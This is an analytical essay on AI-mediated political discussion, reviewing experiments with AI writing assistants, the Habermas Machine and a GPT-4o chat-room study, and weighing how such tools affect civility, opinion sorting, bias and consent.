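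Writers accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted pairs did, and were about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' right to express their views. The assistant didn't change positions on gun laws more than an ordinary conversation did. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

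Argyle and colleagues checked that the rephrased messages covered the same topics as the originals, but two messages about background checks can differ in how firmly they support them. The accepted versions also contained more hedges, which could weaken a position. The survey measured whether people felt understood, not whether their partners could describe their views correctly. A polite acknowledgement written by AI could make people feel better understood even if their partners understood them no better.

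The experiment by Huq and colleagues, run mostly in 2025, tested whether suggestions also affect whom people choose to talk to. Strangers discussed a divisive topic in small chat rooms for four three-minute rounds and could change rooms after each round. Some had no assistant, while others received message suggestions from GPT-4o, which was given one of two prompts. The "individual" prompt told it to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)". The "relational" prompt told it to acknowledge other people's points and look for common ground.

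Huq and colleagues measured sorting with a correlation between the opinions of people in the same room, where 1 means complete sorting by opinion and 0 means random mixing. With the relational assistant, the correlation fell by 0.135 over the session, a significant improvement on having no assistant. The individual assistant had no significant effect on this measure, but it increased the distance between rooms' average opinions.

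Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance during the session, so the relational assistant mainly changed who stayed with whom. Showing people the same advice and letting them write their own messages had no detectable effect. That test ran in May 2026, months after the main experiment, so the comparison is less reliable than the one between the two prompts. The sessions were also short and anonymous, and nobody knows whether people on a real platform would stay longer in groups with mixed views.

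### What debate needs from mediated speech

A debate works only if people can say what they mean. AI can help people who have a clear view but struggle to write it down, or who are rarely heard. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues describe a study in which adding language models to mixed groups of Afghan citizens widened the range of ideas that women contributed. But in the experiment by Huq and colleagues, participants left 96.3% of the suggestions they adopted unchanged when they sent them. The assistant had each person's position from a survey but not their reasons, so a message could support the sender's position with reasons the sender had never considered.

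The Habermas Machine starts from people's own words, and group members can object if a statement misrepresents them. It can still wrongly predict which statements they would prefer. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence in the simulated election.

People also need to judge what others think, and they are often bad at it even without AI. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that Republicans believe 32% of Democrats are LGBTQ, when the true figure is 6%, and that Democrats believe 38% of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure is 2%. An accurate AI summary of what opponents say could correct such stereotypes, but a careless one could reinforce them, because language models tend to produce caricatures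 unless prompted carefully, and writers already seem more extreme to readers when they use AI than when they use their own words.

The third requirement is that no single actor shapes many voices at once. Human mediators have biases too, and outside raters in the Habermas Machine experiments thought the human statements more likely to express the writer's own opinion. But different mediators have different biases. Suppose that 100 human mediators each tilt their group's statement by a random amount, typically 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and are as likely to tilt it one way as the other. The average tilt across all the groups will typically be about

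0.1 / √100 = 0.01

An AI mediator that always tilts statements by 0.03 in the same direction would be fairer than the human mediator in most of the groups, but its average tilt would be three times as large as the human's. An assembly could reduce the risk of a consistent tilt by using several models, if they didn't all tilt the same way.

### The case for concern and the case against

Tsirtsis and colleagues see AI mediation as a new way to influence collective opinion. Earlier research on steering opinion in a network looked at changing the minds of influential people or changing who was connected to whom. A writing tool can influence opinion without doing either, by altering the messages that pass between everyone. On this view, the danger doesn't depend on any one message being persuasive, and a company could shift opinion by accident.

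Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2025) take a broader and more balanced position in *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*. They ask how AI affects citizens' ability to make informed choices, the way elections are run and democratic principles, and they see both opportunities and threats in each area. In the 2024 draft, they argued that if people get political information from chatbots, "even weak biases" could significantly affect what a population believes. They see mediation as one of the opportunities, unsurprisingly, since the team includes Argyle and developers of the Habermas Machine.

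*AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) also warns of dangers beyond election-season fakes: replacing political communication with AI may erode representative democracy, and AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains.

Sceptics answer that people are hard to persuade and that alarming predictions about political technology have a poor record. The 2024 draft itself includes some evidence for this view. None of the three studies that directly tested AI messages tailored to individual voters found them significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, and research has cast doubt on the idea that online "filter bubbles" drive partisanship. The small effect in the eight-week chatbot experiment by Kalla and colleagues also supports the sceptics, as does the lack of visible effects outside experiments.

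This argument counts strongly against the expectation that AI will swing an election by changing minds directly, but less against the worry that it will affect how citizens see one another. In the chat-room experiment, the mix of people in the rooms changed even though hardly anyone changed their opinion. A survey of policy views would have missed that change in the mix.

Sceptics can fairly respond that the researchers wrote the relational prompt to produce that effect. An ordinary writing tool is not designed to do this, and its slant would compete with everything else people read and hear. The case for concern therefore still needs a measurement of how a real tool affects its users' perception of public opinion. Until someone provides one, the evidence justifies monitoring these tools more than alarm about them.

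### When AI makes political language calmer

Suppose a tenant writes to her council, "You have ignored this mould for two years, and now my son is in hospital." An AI assistant suggests rewriting this as, "I understand that you have many priorities, but I remain concerned about the mould and its effect on my family." The second version is more polite, but it drops the two years, the hospital and the accusation, which are the reasons the council should act.

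Readers can learn from a writer's anger how much is at stake and whom the writer holds responsible. If a tool softens every complaint, officials may find it harder to tell an emergency from a mild preference. Softening also affects critics of the status quo more, because people who are content with it have less anger to express. Palomo Hernández makes a related point about agreement, drawing on theorists who regard conflict as an unavoidable part of politics. A minority may need to challenge exactly what everyone currently accepts.

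The case for calmer language is that insults also silence people, by driving them out of the debate. Argyle and colleagues cite research showing that many people avoid online political discussion or get drawn into destructive arguments. They designed their AI assistant to make people feel respected without requiring them to agree. They chose this goal partly because critics had warned against overemphasizing civility.

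The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave extra weight to the minority's position, but the analysis measured only which side a text took, not how urgently its writers felt. Group members were also somewhat more likely to move towards the majority than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

A better assistant would distinguish abuse from anger. It could suggest removing a slur while keeping the accusation, the facts and the force of the demand. It could also make no suggestions when a message is already civil, whereas Argyle and colleagues' assistant intervened at every other turn regardless of tone. To test such a tool, researchers could ask recipients what the writer wants, how strongly and why, and compare their answers with the writer's own. If people felt more respected but understood the grievance less well, the gain in civility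 would not be worth the loss of understanding. The same applies to AI news summaries, which tend to tone down the anger in the original articles.

### A chosen mediator and a default button

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, and they could criticise them or vote against them. Argyle and colleagues gave users of their assistant a short tutorial and always let them keep their original message. An "Improve my post" button gives people less information and control. Its purpose is unclear, it may present only one version, and the people who read the post have no say in whether it is used.

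AI-mediated text can be slanted even when people consent to the mediation. Writers in earlier experiments accepted most AI text even after a warning that it exaggerates, and a group can approve a slanted statement without noticing the slant. But a visible purpose gives people a standard for complaint. A member of an assembly can say that a mediator has failed to represent the group, because that is its job, whereas a user would find it much harder to say that a button has failed to "improve" a post.

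Installing something like the relational assistant for everyone would not be a neutral choice either, even if the platform hoped to reduce segregation, because the platform would be deciding for users that they should sound more conciliatory. Many users might welcome it, but a campaigner might have good reasons not to soften their tone. An option labelled "help me find common ground", switched off by default, would offer the same help to people who want it.

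Telling people that AI will mediate a debate may put some of them off. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If those people stayed away, even a fair mediator would produce a statement that left out their views. An assembly could offer them a human mediator instead, at greater expense. Hiding the AI would attract more participants, but it would deny them the choice that made the mediator legitimate.

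Real stakes could also give people a reason to misrepresent their opinions, which the experiments didn't test. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that the mediator depends on people stating their opinions sincerely. If a statement were going to influence a law, an organised group might submit exaggerated opinions to shift the text in its favour. Opponents who suspected this would have little reason to be moderate. Because participants never meet, they couldn't question one another to check.
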